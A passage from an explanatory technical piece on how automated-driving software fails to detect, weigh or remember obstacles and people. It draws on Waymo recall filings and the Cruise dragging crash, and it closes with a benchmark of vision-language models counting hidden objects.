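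Rai and colleagues suspect that the frames were too far apart, at about three per second. A car at 100 km/h moves nearly 9 metres between frames and 62 metres over eight frames. Over those 62 metres, the box from the opening example would grow from 6 pixels to 25, so the frames have little in common. A higher frame rate might help but would require more computing per second, and de Martino and colleagues regard large general-purpose vision models as too slow for the computers inside vehicles.

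They made PixOOD much faster. The original ran at about 4 frames per second on an in-vehicle computer, even with a small vision network and images 640 pixels wide. By moving all the calculations to the graphics processor and compiling the program for it, they reached 75 frames per second, and 182 on a desktop computer. But they measured these speeds on images 640 pixels wide and the AP of 87.5% on images 2,048 pixels wide. In a 640-pixel image, the box 83 metres ahead is two pixels across, a seventh of the width of a PixOOD patch.

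## Chains, gates and closed lanes: robotaxis and barriers

A chain across a driveway can be as hard to detect as a small box on a motorway, and a driver also has to know that the chain closes the driveway. Cones close a lane even though the gaps between them are wide enough for a car. Software can therefore fail at a barrier in three ways. It may not detect the barrier. It may detect it but give it too little weight, as if it were a plastic bag. Or it may label every cone correctly and still not register that the lane is closed.

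The fullest public record of such failures comes from Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its driverless cars use lidar, radar and cameras. US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and a recall begins with such a report. Waymo owns its whole fleet and usually installs corrected software before it files, so its recalls seldom require a garage visit. Waymo writes the reports itself, so the causes in them are the company's own account.

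The table lists eight recalls. Details of the last two come from press accounts of the filings.

| Filed | Cars | What the cars did | State of the remedy at filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two hit the same towed pickup | New software in all cars by 12 January |
| June 2024 | 672 | One hit a utility pole | New software and map in all cars by 6 June |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times | New software in all cars by December 2024 |
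| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | New software in all cars by 17 November |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | One drove on into floodwater | Limits on where and when cars drive; final fix in development |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software fix not yet in place; all cars had it by 29 June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Cars kept off freeways; fix in development |
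| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | New software in all cars by 6 November |

As the robotaxi fleet grows, its cars meet more barriers, so a longer list of incidents does not by itself mean that the software got worse.

### Sixteen collisions with chains and gates

NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo on 13 May 2024. Its opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. Cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, driven in opposing lanes and entered construction zones. Ten days later, in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), the agency added nine reports and asked Waymo to explain the decisions behind each incident. NHTSA knew of no injuries but wrote that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

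That remark makes darkness or bad weather an unlikely explanation. It doesn't show which step in the software failed, because an object that is obvious to a person may return only a few laser echoes.

Waymo gives the timeline in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The agency had cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo then reported nine more between February and December 2024. Waymo says its engineers had already identified chains and gates as a weakness and were working on updates when the investigation began. The last update, dated 7 November 2024, reached every car by 26 December. The last collision happened on 11 December, during that rollout, and Waymo doesn't specify which version the car was running.

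Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 1 May 2025, more than four months after the last car had received the update, so the recall did not change the cars on the road. Waymo wrote that the new version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gave no figure.

Waymo's only explanation was that the collisions were due to how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection" (ADS stands for automated driving system). It left the field for a description of the cause unreported. The explanation could mean that the software detected the barrier badly, or that it detected the barrier but gave it too little weight, and the cause may have differed between collisions. Waymo didn't say whether the software represented what a chain or gate was for.

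### How much of a chain the sensors get

To estimate roughly how plausible a sensing failure is, suppose a chain 3 cm thick hangs level across a driveway and a car approaches at 15 mph (6.7 metres per second). With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 6.7 + 6.7² ÷ (2 × 7) = about 10 metres to stop. At that distance, lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart are 3.5 cm apart, so most scans put a row of points on the chain. In a camera with the 1,774-pixel focal length used above for the box on the motorway, the chain is about 5 pixels thick.

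At 30 mph the car needs 26 metres to stop. At that distance the rows of lidar beams are 9 cm apart, so a level chain falls between them in about two scans out of three, and the chain is only 2 pixels thick in the camera image. But a sagging chain would cross several rows, and the rows shift as the car moves, so a few points would probably land on it. Waymo's sensors may also have finer resolution than assumed here.

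At driveway speeds, then, the sensors should usually pick up something. Deciding whether to brake is harder, because a few points in midair could also be spray, dust or a drifting leaf. Braking for every such cluster would bring back the false alarms that troubled Uber, but software that filters out sparse points can also filter out the chain.

Robotaxis that rely mainly on cameras, such as Tesla's, have less information for detecting barriers. A steel bollard 10 cm wide is 18 pixels across from 10 metres away, which is enough for a network to recognise, but if the network misses it, the car has no lidar points to show that something solid is there. Lidar helps much less with closed lanes, since Waymo's cars had it when they drove between the cones.

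### A pole with a low score and a pickup going sideways

The two recalls of 2024 came with more specific explanations. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the road, and the car's map had no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
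2. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. A car needs some such estimate so that it can drive through fallen leaves but not into a wall. The software had detected the pole, since it gave the pole a score. This is the clearest case in the filings of an object that the car sensed but scored too low.

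Waymo changed both the software's response to poles and the map, adding hard edges around them. The map helps only with things that stay in place. If someone hangs a chain across a driveway at closing time and unhooks it in the morning, a mapping car that passes at noon will record an open driveway. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked how Waymo handles traffic control devices that people move after the company has mapped an area.

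Forecasting failed, as at Tempe, when two Waymos hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the truck drove in the central turn lane while part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit it too. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion, but it doesn't describe the prediction. A pickup normally travels roughly where its wheels point, but this one went wherever the tow truck went. A program could forecast that only if it treated the two vehicles as connected.

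Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare, which is probably true, but two of its cars got it wrong within minutes. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so if one misreads a scene, the next is likely to misread it too. Two human drivers' errors would have been more independent.

Waymo finished updating its cars for this problem in January 2024. But NHTSA's list from that May includes a Waymo that repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree in Phoenix. In its June letter, the agency asked how the software handles normally stationary things that appear to be moving, such as objects on a trailer.

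### Reading cones as a closed lane

In the same June letter, NHTSA grouped gates and chains that control traffic on private property with signs and signals, so it was asking about them as instructions as well as obstacles. That difference is central to the freeway incidents of 2026, because a car can enter a closed lane without touching anything.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some countermeasures in place. On 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it neared a merge.

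Waymo first reported these 13 events on 17 June, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It wrote that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs. For the Bay Area, it said the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Those explanations call for different repairs. A detector can box and label a cone, but a construction zone has to be inferred from cones, signs, parked trucks and people in bright vests. The seven cars passed between the cones, which suggests that the software had detected them well enough to steer around them. Either it failed to infer that the cones formed a line it must not cross, or it gave that line too little weight when something else on the road seemed more urgent. Putting other hazards first can be reasonable, since clipping a cone is better than hitting a car,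 but it is dangerous when workers may be standing in the lane beyond the cones.

The June report described the remedy only as future software and new operating procedures. According to the amended version of 2 July, Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, let cars back onto freeways from 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be inside one. Waymo also arranged for more help from remote staff in that situation. These last two measures apply only after a car has entered a construction zone, so the company was evidently unsure that recognition would always work.

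Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recall documents list eight such incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another incident, police were driving slowly across the freeway in a rolling roadblock to hold back traffic, and a Waymo tried to overtake them, briefly using the shoulder until they blocked it. The car probably detected the police vehicles without trouble. But a rolling roadblock has no cones, signs or barriers, so a driver can recognise it only from how the vehicles are arranged and who is driving them.

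California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed the new recall on 19 November. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving in it. No one was hurt and nothing was hit. Waymo's description doesn't show whether the cars failed to detect the cones or detected them but misunderstood what they meant.

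Eleven incidents in under six weeks suggest that the June remedy was insufficient, particularly as cars still continued along the closed lanes after entering them. Whether the remedy reduced the rate of incidents is unknown, because the fleet was growing and a comparison would require the number of freeway miles driven in each period. The June recall also covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system, while the November recall includes the sixth.

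### Floodwater, school buses and a hidden police officer

In three other recalls the car detected what mattered and even began to respond correctly. The simplest involved flooding. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding, without changing how they responded to water. It later kept them off freeways in much the same way.

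American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, but some then set off again too early. The company explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting behind a bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive off to clear the road.

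So the car had recognised the bus and applied the rule, but a second rule then overrode it. Waymo counted 12 citations linked to this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025. By 17 November it had installed a fix so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped.

The fix may not have been enough. The NTSB is investigating incidents involving school buses in Austin, Texas, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars, to check formally whether an earlier remedy worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

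The defective software was in wide use for only about two months, and the period since the fix is much longer, so most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it lowered their rate. Waymo's report mentions an increase in the rate at which its cars passed school buses, which implies that some had done so before the faulty release, for other reasons. The update could therefore have corrected the behaviour it targeted and left the rest. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, on the blog Bot Mutiny (2026), reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though a car gets a citation only if someone records it and the police follow up. The query will examine what caused the later incidents.

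The second November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The car seems to have dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and still wanted the car to wait. This looks similar to the failure at Tempe, where Uber's software lost an object's position history when the object's label changed.

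### Crashes per mile

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers dates to September 2026. If that is even roughly right, it matters more to most passengers than all eight recalls. But the comparison is Waymo's own, and comparisons of this kind have several known weaknesses.

Robotaxi operators must report even minor collisions to the federal government, while figures for human drivers come largely from police reports, which miss many small crashes. Researchers therefore have to judge which robotaxi collisions a person would have reported. This problem is smaller for serious crashes, which nearly always reach the police. The comparison must also use human drivers on similar roads. Waymo avoids flood-prone places in bad weather and, since November, freeways, so a human average that includes those conditions would make Waymo look safer than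 it is by comparison. The average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is easier to beat than the record of sober people in new cars.

Serious crashes are also rare, which makes the percentage uncertain. As an invented example, suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the distance a robotaxi fleet has covered, and the fleet had one, a reduction of 95%. A fleet whose true average over that distance was 5.6 crashes would still have one or none about 2.5% of the time, so the data would also be compatible with a true reduction of only 72%. A longer distance would narrow the range.

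Nobody was injured in the collisions with chains, the pole and the pickup, or in the closed-lane incidents of October and November, so they hardly affect a figure for serious crashes. Outcomes other than injury are also worth counting. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. People work on foot in closed lanes, and in the invented example a single crash there would cut the reduction from 95% to 90%.

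## San Francisco, 2023: a person the car lost from view

In the collision behind Waymo's hand-signal recall, the car apparently dropped an officer's instruction once something blocked its view. Three years earlier, a driverless car in San Francisco lost track of a person. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk, and the impact threw her in front of the driverless car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

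The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and had nobody on board. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and published a partly redacted version of the analysis with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, merged the timelines in the two reports and judged the car more harshly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had not told regulators outright about the dragging.

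### The timeline

The car was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a Nissan to its left. Both set off when the light turned green. The woman was crossing on the far side of the intersection, from right to left, against the pedestrian signal. Times are in seconds before (−) or after the car hit her.

| Time | What happened | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The woman walks towards the intersection | Labels her a pedestrian and starts tracking her |
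| −7.9 | She steps into the far crosswalk | Forecasts that she will clear the car's lane, and accelerates |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | Keeps tracking her |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | Does not change its plan |
| −2.0 | She is tumbling over the Nissan | Loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Detects her only now and then |
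| −0.41 | | Forecasts a collision with "occupied space" |
| −0.3 | | Labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | | Brakes and steers right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Records a collision on its side |
| 1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second | Starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | |

For 35 seconds the software labelled the woman a pedestrian and tracked her without a break, which Uber's software at Tempe never did. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the software forecast for her and the Nissan came together, so it could have predicted that first collision. But Exponent found that the planning software compared each path only with the car's own route. Neither path crossed that route, so the car kept its speed for about a second after the collision and then sped up slightly.

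The car then stopped tracking the woman continuously. The published version of Exponent's analysis gives no reason, but she was on the Nissan's bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and her shape and movement were probably too unlike a walking person's for the car to keep track of her.

Cruise had programmed the car to treat an unidentified object in its path as a possible pedestrian, so it braked hard even though it could not reliably classify what was there. But it braked so late that it slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit the woman.

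### How the car hid her from its own sensors

Just before impact, the car's own body blocked its view of the woman. Any vehicle with sensors on its roof has a blind area around its body. Suppose a lidar sits 2 metres above the road, and the front edge of the bonnet is 2 metres ahead of it and 1 metre high. The lowest beam that clears the bonnet drops 1 metre for every 2 metres it travels forward, so it reaches the road 2 metres beyond the bumper. A person lying on the road, 30 cm high, would be hidden within 1.4 metres of the bumper. At 18.6 mph, the car covers that distance in a sixth of a second. These dimensions are invented, and Cruise's car had several lidars, so its real blind area had a different shape.

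In the actual crash, according to Exponent, only one of the woman's legs, raised and bent out towards the next lane, was still in view of the relevant lidars. When the car registers a contact, its collision software uses the object's latest tracked positions to work out where it hit the car. The woman's tracked positions were sparse and wrongly put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact although the front bumper had hit her.

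That error determined the car's next action. Cruise's rule was to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal impact with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suspects Cruise chose this rule because city officials and the public had criticised its cars for blocking traffic. He considers it a mistake to let the car move by itself after any impact that might involve a pedestrian.

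The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed there even under the rule for side impacts. But its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, and the software rejected the spot as a place to stop. Exponent lists the map error as a contributing factor. Koopman replies that maps will always contain errors, so a map error should not be able to make a car drag someone.

The missing label made no difference at this stage, because the collision software treated everything that wasn't a motor vehicle as it would a pedestrian. The software failed because it had the wrong position, unlike at Tempe, where Uber's software had the right position but the wrong label.

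### Signs of a person under the car

The car's sensors kept producing evidence of the woman after the impact.

| Seconds after impact | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her and sets off the anti-lock brakes | The car goes on braking to a stop |
| 0 to 8.8 | Her feet and lower legs are in the left side camera's picture | The software briefly detects the legs but neither labels nor tracks them |
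| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion and sets off traction control | The car drives on |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel has turned by a different amount from the others | The software registers a fault in the car and begins to stop |

The last sign, uneven wheel speeds, made the car stop dragging the person. Cruise had written that response for malfunctions such as a failed wheel sensor, and nothing in the software connected them with a person under the car. Without that response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

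Cruise had apparently not trained its software on pictures of legs sticking out from under a car. Koopman argues that recognising them would have been enough to prevent the dragging, even without a sensor under the floor. But the next trapped person might not be in any camera's view. A more general remedy would use what had happened seconds earlier. A slipping wheel can mean a wet road, but if a person has just landed in front of the car and no sensor has detected her leaving, it may mean she is underneath.

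### What it would take to remember her

Psychologists use the term object permanence for the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSight*, turn this into a requirement for driving software. Let oₜⁱ be 1 if the sensors detect road user *i* at time *t* and 0 if they don't, and let Rₜ be the set of road users the software has on record at that time. Then:

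(oₜⁱ = 0, and oₛⁱ = 1 at some earlier time *s*) ⇒ Rₜ contains an entry for *i*

A car must keep a record of anyone it has detected, even while that person is hidden. At Tempe, Uber's software discarded an object's past positions but kept the object. Cruise's software stopped tracking the woman altogether, although she was only a few metres away.

A tracker has to distinguish "not detected" from "not there" to meet the requirement. Suppose the software estimates a 99% probability that a person is close by, and a lidar scan detects a person in plain view 95% of the time. Each empty scan multiplies the odds, which start at 99 to 1, by 0.05. After three empty scans, or 0.3 seconds at ten scans a second, the probability falls to about 1%, which is sensible on an open road. But if the person may be lying where a scan would detect her only 10% of the time, each empty scan multiplies the odds by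 0.9. The probability is still 98.6% after three scans and 92% after 20. The tracker therefore needs a record of the places its sensors cover badly, including the space around and under its own car.

The car also has to estimate where the hidden person is. *Immortal Tracker* (2021) assumes that a lost object keeps moving as it did before, and never deletes it. This is because, in the paper's test of an earlier tracker on Waymo's public driving data, dropping vehicles too soon caused 99.9% of the cases in which a vehicle lost its identity.

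A tracker can reasonably guess that a car passing behind a lorry will keep the same speed and direction, but this is a poor guess for a pedestrian whom a car has just hit. At her earlier speed of 2.6 mph, the woman would have moved 2 metres in the 1.7 seconds she spent on the Nissan. The Nissan, at 21.7 mph, covered about 17 metres in that time. A tracker that assumed she was still moving at walking pace would have placed her far behind her true position, perhaps still in the crosswalk. It would have needed to represent the collision and allow for a wide range of places where she might land, including the lane of the car tracking her.

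Training can work against this kind of memory. Papais and colleagues used nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings in which about 30% of road users are completely hidden at any moment. The usual labels leave out these hidden road users, and the standard scoring counts a correct box around a hidden car as a false alarm. SparseDrive, the driving network they started from, had a mean average precision of 0 on hidden road users. They added the hidden road users to the labels by filling in the missing stretches of each path, but retraining on these labels raised the score only to 0.021. They then added a component that forecasts each known road user's position from its past motion, without using the new camera images, and a later stage that merges these forecasts with new detections. The full version scored 0.249. With the usual labels, the same components left the score at 0, so the network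 needed both the new components and the new labels.

The memory also improved the planned routes. In 600 samples where a hidden road user came near the planned route, the routes led to collisions about half as often as SparseDrive's. The test compared the routes with recorded drives, and no car followed them.

A score of 0.249 is still low, and the test leaves out the hardest cases. Papais and colleagues filled in the hidden paths by assuming fairly smooth motion, so the test excludes sudden stops and turns behind an obstacle. It would also exclude a person thrown from one lane into another. Models can also fail when motion is smooth. *iSEE* (2026) reports that a model that learns object permanence without labels sometimes moves its remembered position of a hidden object the wrong way, moves it while the object stays still, or keeps it still while the object moves.

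A tracker should not delete a person after the usual short wait, since time alone doesn't show that they have left. It would be safer to keep the entry until the sensors had a clear view of everywhere the person could be, or until a human had checked. The drawback is what Papais and colleagues call false persistence, in which the car goes on reacting to someone who has gone. On a motorway that could cause needless hard braking, but a car that has just stopped after hitting something would only block a lane.

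Koopman recommends waiting for remote staff in that situation. Cruise's staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again in less than two seconds.

### Could the car have stopped?

The reports that Cruise commissioned attribute the crash mainly to the Nissan's driver, who fled. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the crash would never have happened without that driver, but that this was only part of the story. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, and concluded that the car might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision. Cruise went further in its own summary, writing that the car "unavoidably struck her".

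Koopman bases his reply on Exponent's own finding that the car had to begin braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid any contact. At that moment the woman had just landed in its lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) ahead, and the car was travelling at 18.4 mph. The car issued the braking command about half a second later.

The figure is correct, but the software would have had to react the instant she landed. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs 4.8 metres to stop from 18.4 mph. It covers the remaining 1.7 metres in 0.2 seconds, about the time brakes need to take hold. Koopman accepts that some delay may be unavoidable in practice, but says that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced her injuries. Exponent agrees that earlier braking could have made the impact less severe but did not calculate by how much. Under the same assumptions, a braking command 0.5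 seconds before impact would have cut the speed at contact from 18.6 mph to about 13.

The case against the car is stronger if the time is counted from when the Nissan hit her. The car then had 2.1 seconds to begin braking, ample time for a computer. Exponent argues that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either, since people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and then need more than a second to brake. But by Exponent's deadline, a driver who reacted in 2 seconds would have braked just in time. Many drivers would have been slower, and some might not have seen the impact because of glare or the windscreen pillar. So "unavoidably" is accurate for most human drivers but not for software that had recorded both the woman and the Nissan.

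Koopman also criticizes what the car did earlier. While the woman was crossing its lane, it accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it had correctly forecast that she would be clear in time. But California's road rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left the car less time when she came back. This argument calls for some caution, because a car that braked hard for every near miss in the next lane would cause rear-end collisions. Easing off carries much less of that risk than an emergency stop, though, and from 13.5 mph the same braking would have needed only about half the distance.

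Exponent and Koopman can both be right about faults. Exponent uses the word for a component that breaks or a program that departs from its design. Koopman uses the engineering term functional insufficiency for a system that works as designed but whose design doesn't cope with the situation. He accepts the report's basic facts but warns that a company-funded report probably favours the company. There is little left to dispute about the dragging, since Exponent itself concluded that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

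Cruise employees and Koopman also disagree about whether anyone should have planned for such a crash. The employees called the sequence an "insane hypothetical", while Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a car will knock a pedestrian into another lane. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

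### What the recall changed

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a narrow defect, in which a car might pull over when it should stay still after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground in its path. The company updated the collision detection software and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. The report doesn't mention any change to how the car forecasts collisions between other road users, how long it keeps track of a person it can't detect, or how soon it brakes.

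Cruise estimated that the defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles from all causes, so at the higher rate in Cruise's estimate, this defect alone would add a serious risk.

NHTSA had opened its investigation to examine whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general. It reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries, and noted that the car had tried to avoid each collision. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall, which covers only what a car does after a collision. By then Cruise had ceased operations, and none of its software was in use on public roads.

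## Counting what is hidden

Cruise's software had detected the woman before it lost track of her, so it only had to keep her in memory. A single photograph has no earlier frames, so a program can infer hidden objects only from what is still in view. A person who sees a tray of bread rolls with a cloth over one corner can work out the total from the rows. *CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models can do the same.

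### Covering part of a pattern

CAPTURe has two parts. The first contains 924 photographs of 92 kinds of object, such as bottle caps, cans and bread rolls. They come from FSC-147, a public collection for testing counting programs, in which annotators have marked every object. GPT-4o picked out photographs of regularly arranged objects, and the researchers checked these by hand. They then drew a black box over some of the objects, leaving enough of the pattern in view to work out the rest. The average photograph has 61 objects, 14 of them under the box.

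The second part contains 1,250 drawings of 5 to 15 dots or squares in a rectangle, circle or triangle. The average drawing has 10 shapes, with 2.7 under the box. Every photograph and drawing also has a version without the box.

The model is prompted to assume that the pattern continues behind the box and to give the total number of objects. The error for each answer is the difference between the answer and the true number, divided by their sum. For one photograph, the true number of bottle caps was 19 and GPT-4o answered 23, so the error was 4/42, or 9.5%. An answer without a usable number counts as a 100% error. These percentages are smaller than ordinary percentage errors. A model that always reported a quarter too few objects would have an error of 0.25/1.75, or 14.3%, instead of 25%.

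| Error (%) | Photographs, no box | Photographs, box | Drawings, no box | Drawings, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Molmo | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| InternVL2 | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Average | 21.1 | 27.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 |

Three students who did not know the task tried 100 covered images from each part. Their error was 3.8% on photographs and 0.9% on drawings, while the four models averaged 26.8% and 15.0% on the same images. The researchers had discarded images whose pattern a person could not complete, which explains why people did well but not why the models did so much worse.

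A program that counted the visible shapes perfectly and ignored the box would have an error of about 16% on the average drawing (2.7 ÷ 17.3). GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL did better than that, so they must have inferred some of the hidden shapes. Molmo and InternVL2 did slightly worse.

### Counting, seeing or completing

On photographs, the models' average error was 21.1% without the box and 27.4% with it, so about three quarters of the error does not come from hiding objects. For GPT-4o, the share is nine tenths. Some of this error may occur because objects cover too few visual tokens. The drawings avoid that problem, and on them the box accounts for about a third of the average error.

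Molmo also made errors that weren't visual. It sometimes rambled without reaching a number, which counted as a 100% error. When the researchers let it try again with less randomness, its error fell from 8.4% to 2.9% on uncovered drawings, but only from 17.7% to 15.9% on covered ones, so the box was Molmo's main difficulty on the covered drawings.

Pothiraj and colleagues then gave three of the models various kinds of help with the covered photographs. They left out Molmo because its prompt limit would have cut off the lists of positions.

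| Error on photographs (%) | GPT-4o | InternVL2 | Qwen2-VL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, no help | 14.8 | 32.9 | 29.3 | 25.7 |
| Box, with positions of visible objects | 9.2 | 25.1 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| Box, with positions of all objects | 2.9 | 17.5 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Box area painted in by an image generator | 15.9 | 31.1 | 22.6 | 23.2 |
| No box, no help | 13.3 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 19.5 |

The prompt gave the positions as pairs of pixel coordinates. With the positions of all objects, a model only has to count the items in a list, so the remaining 10.0% comes from miscounting that list. With the positions of only the visible objects, it still has to infer the hidden ones. Even so, all three models did better with the box and this list than with no box and no list. Finding the visible objects in the image was therefore a bigger handicap than the box.

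The list makes the result harder to interpret, however, because a model no longer has to count the listed objects and can also work out the pattern by arithmetic. In one photograph of cans, the six listed positions fall into four columns and three rows, so a model can calculate that there are 12 cans without seeing a grid. The test therefore can't separate finding the objects from seeing how they are arranged. Inferring the hidden objects was still difficult with this help, since the error was 7 points higher than with all the positions.

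Painting in the hidden area helped much less. Perfect painting could only have lowered the average error to 19.5%, the models' error without a box, and the generator achieved about 40% of that reduction. GPT-4o, which could have improved by only 1.4 points, got slightly worse. The generator sometimes painted the wrong pattern.

Recognising the pattern was a smaller problem for the two best models. Asked whether a covered drawing showed a rectangle, a triangle or a circle, Qwen2-VL was right 86% of the time and GPT-4o 79%. InternVL2 got 47%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. But a model can recognise a triangle without knowing how many shapes form it. When the researchers asked only how many objects were hidden in the photographs, the error was 26% for GPT-4o, 33% for Qwen2-VL, 76% for InternVL2 and 97% for Molmo. Always answering zero would give an error of 100%. Molmo had learned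 to count by pointing at objects, which may be why it did worst.

The models also favoured familiar numbers. GPT-4o answered 8, 9, 10 and 12 too often, and InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL answered 5 and 10 too often. This resembles the way models guess an object's name from its surroundings.

CountGD, a specialised program that counts only visible objects, did better than all four VLMs. Because its developers had trained it on FSC-147, Pothiraj and colleagues used only the 149 photographs from that collection's test set. CountGD's error was 3.2% without the box and 10.3% with it. When the VLMs received CountGD's count in the prompt, their errors fell considerably but on the whole stayed above CountGD's. So adding their estimates of the hidden objects seems to have made the total less accurate.

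A VLM can get part of this help without a second program. According to the survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), VLMs often match or beat specialised counters when prompted to locate each object before counting.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published CAPTURe results for models released in 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Related tests suggest that plain counting is still a weakness. In Deng, Qiao and Wan's *HoloCount* (2026), Qwen3.5-35B gave exactly the right number for 91% of ordinary counting questions but 65% of those where objects heavily overlapped. Kimi-K2.6 scored 89% and 61%. The two sets use different photographs, so overlap may not explain the whole drop. *HoloCount* also leaves out ambiguous pictures, including those where nobody can tell how many objects are hidden.

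Deng and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 models of six sizes counted 11 to 15 points more accurately across the whole benchmark when they reasoned before answering. Extra reasoning had not helped in the tests with out-of-place objects. Counting may benefit more because it can be done in steps, such as listing the objects row by row.

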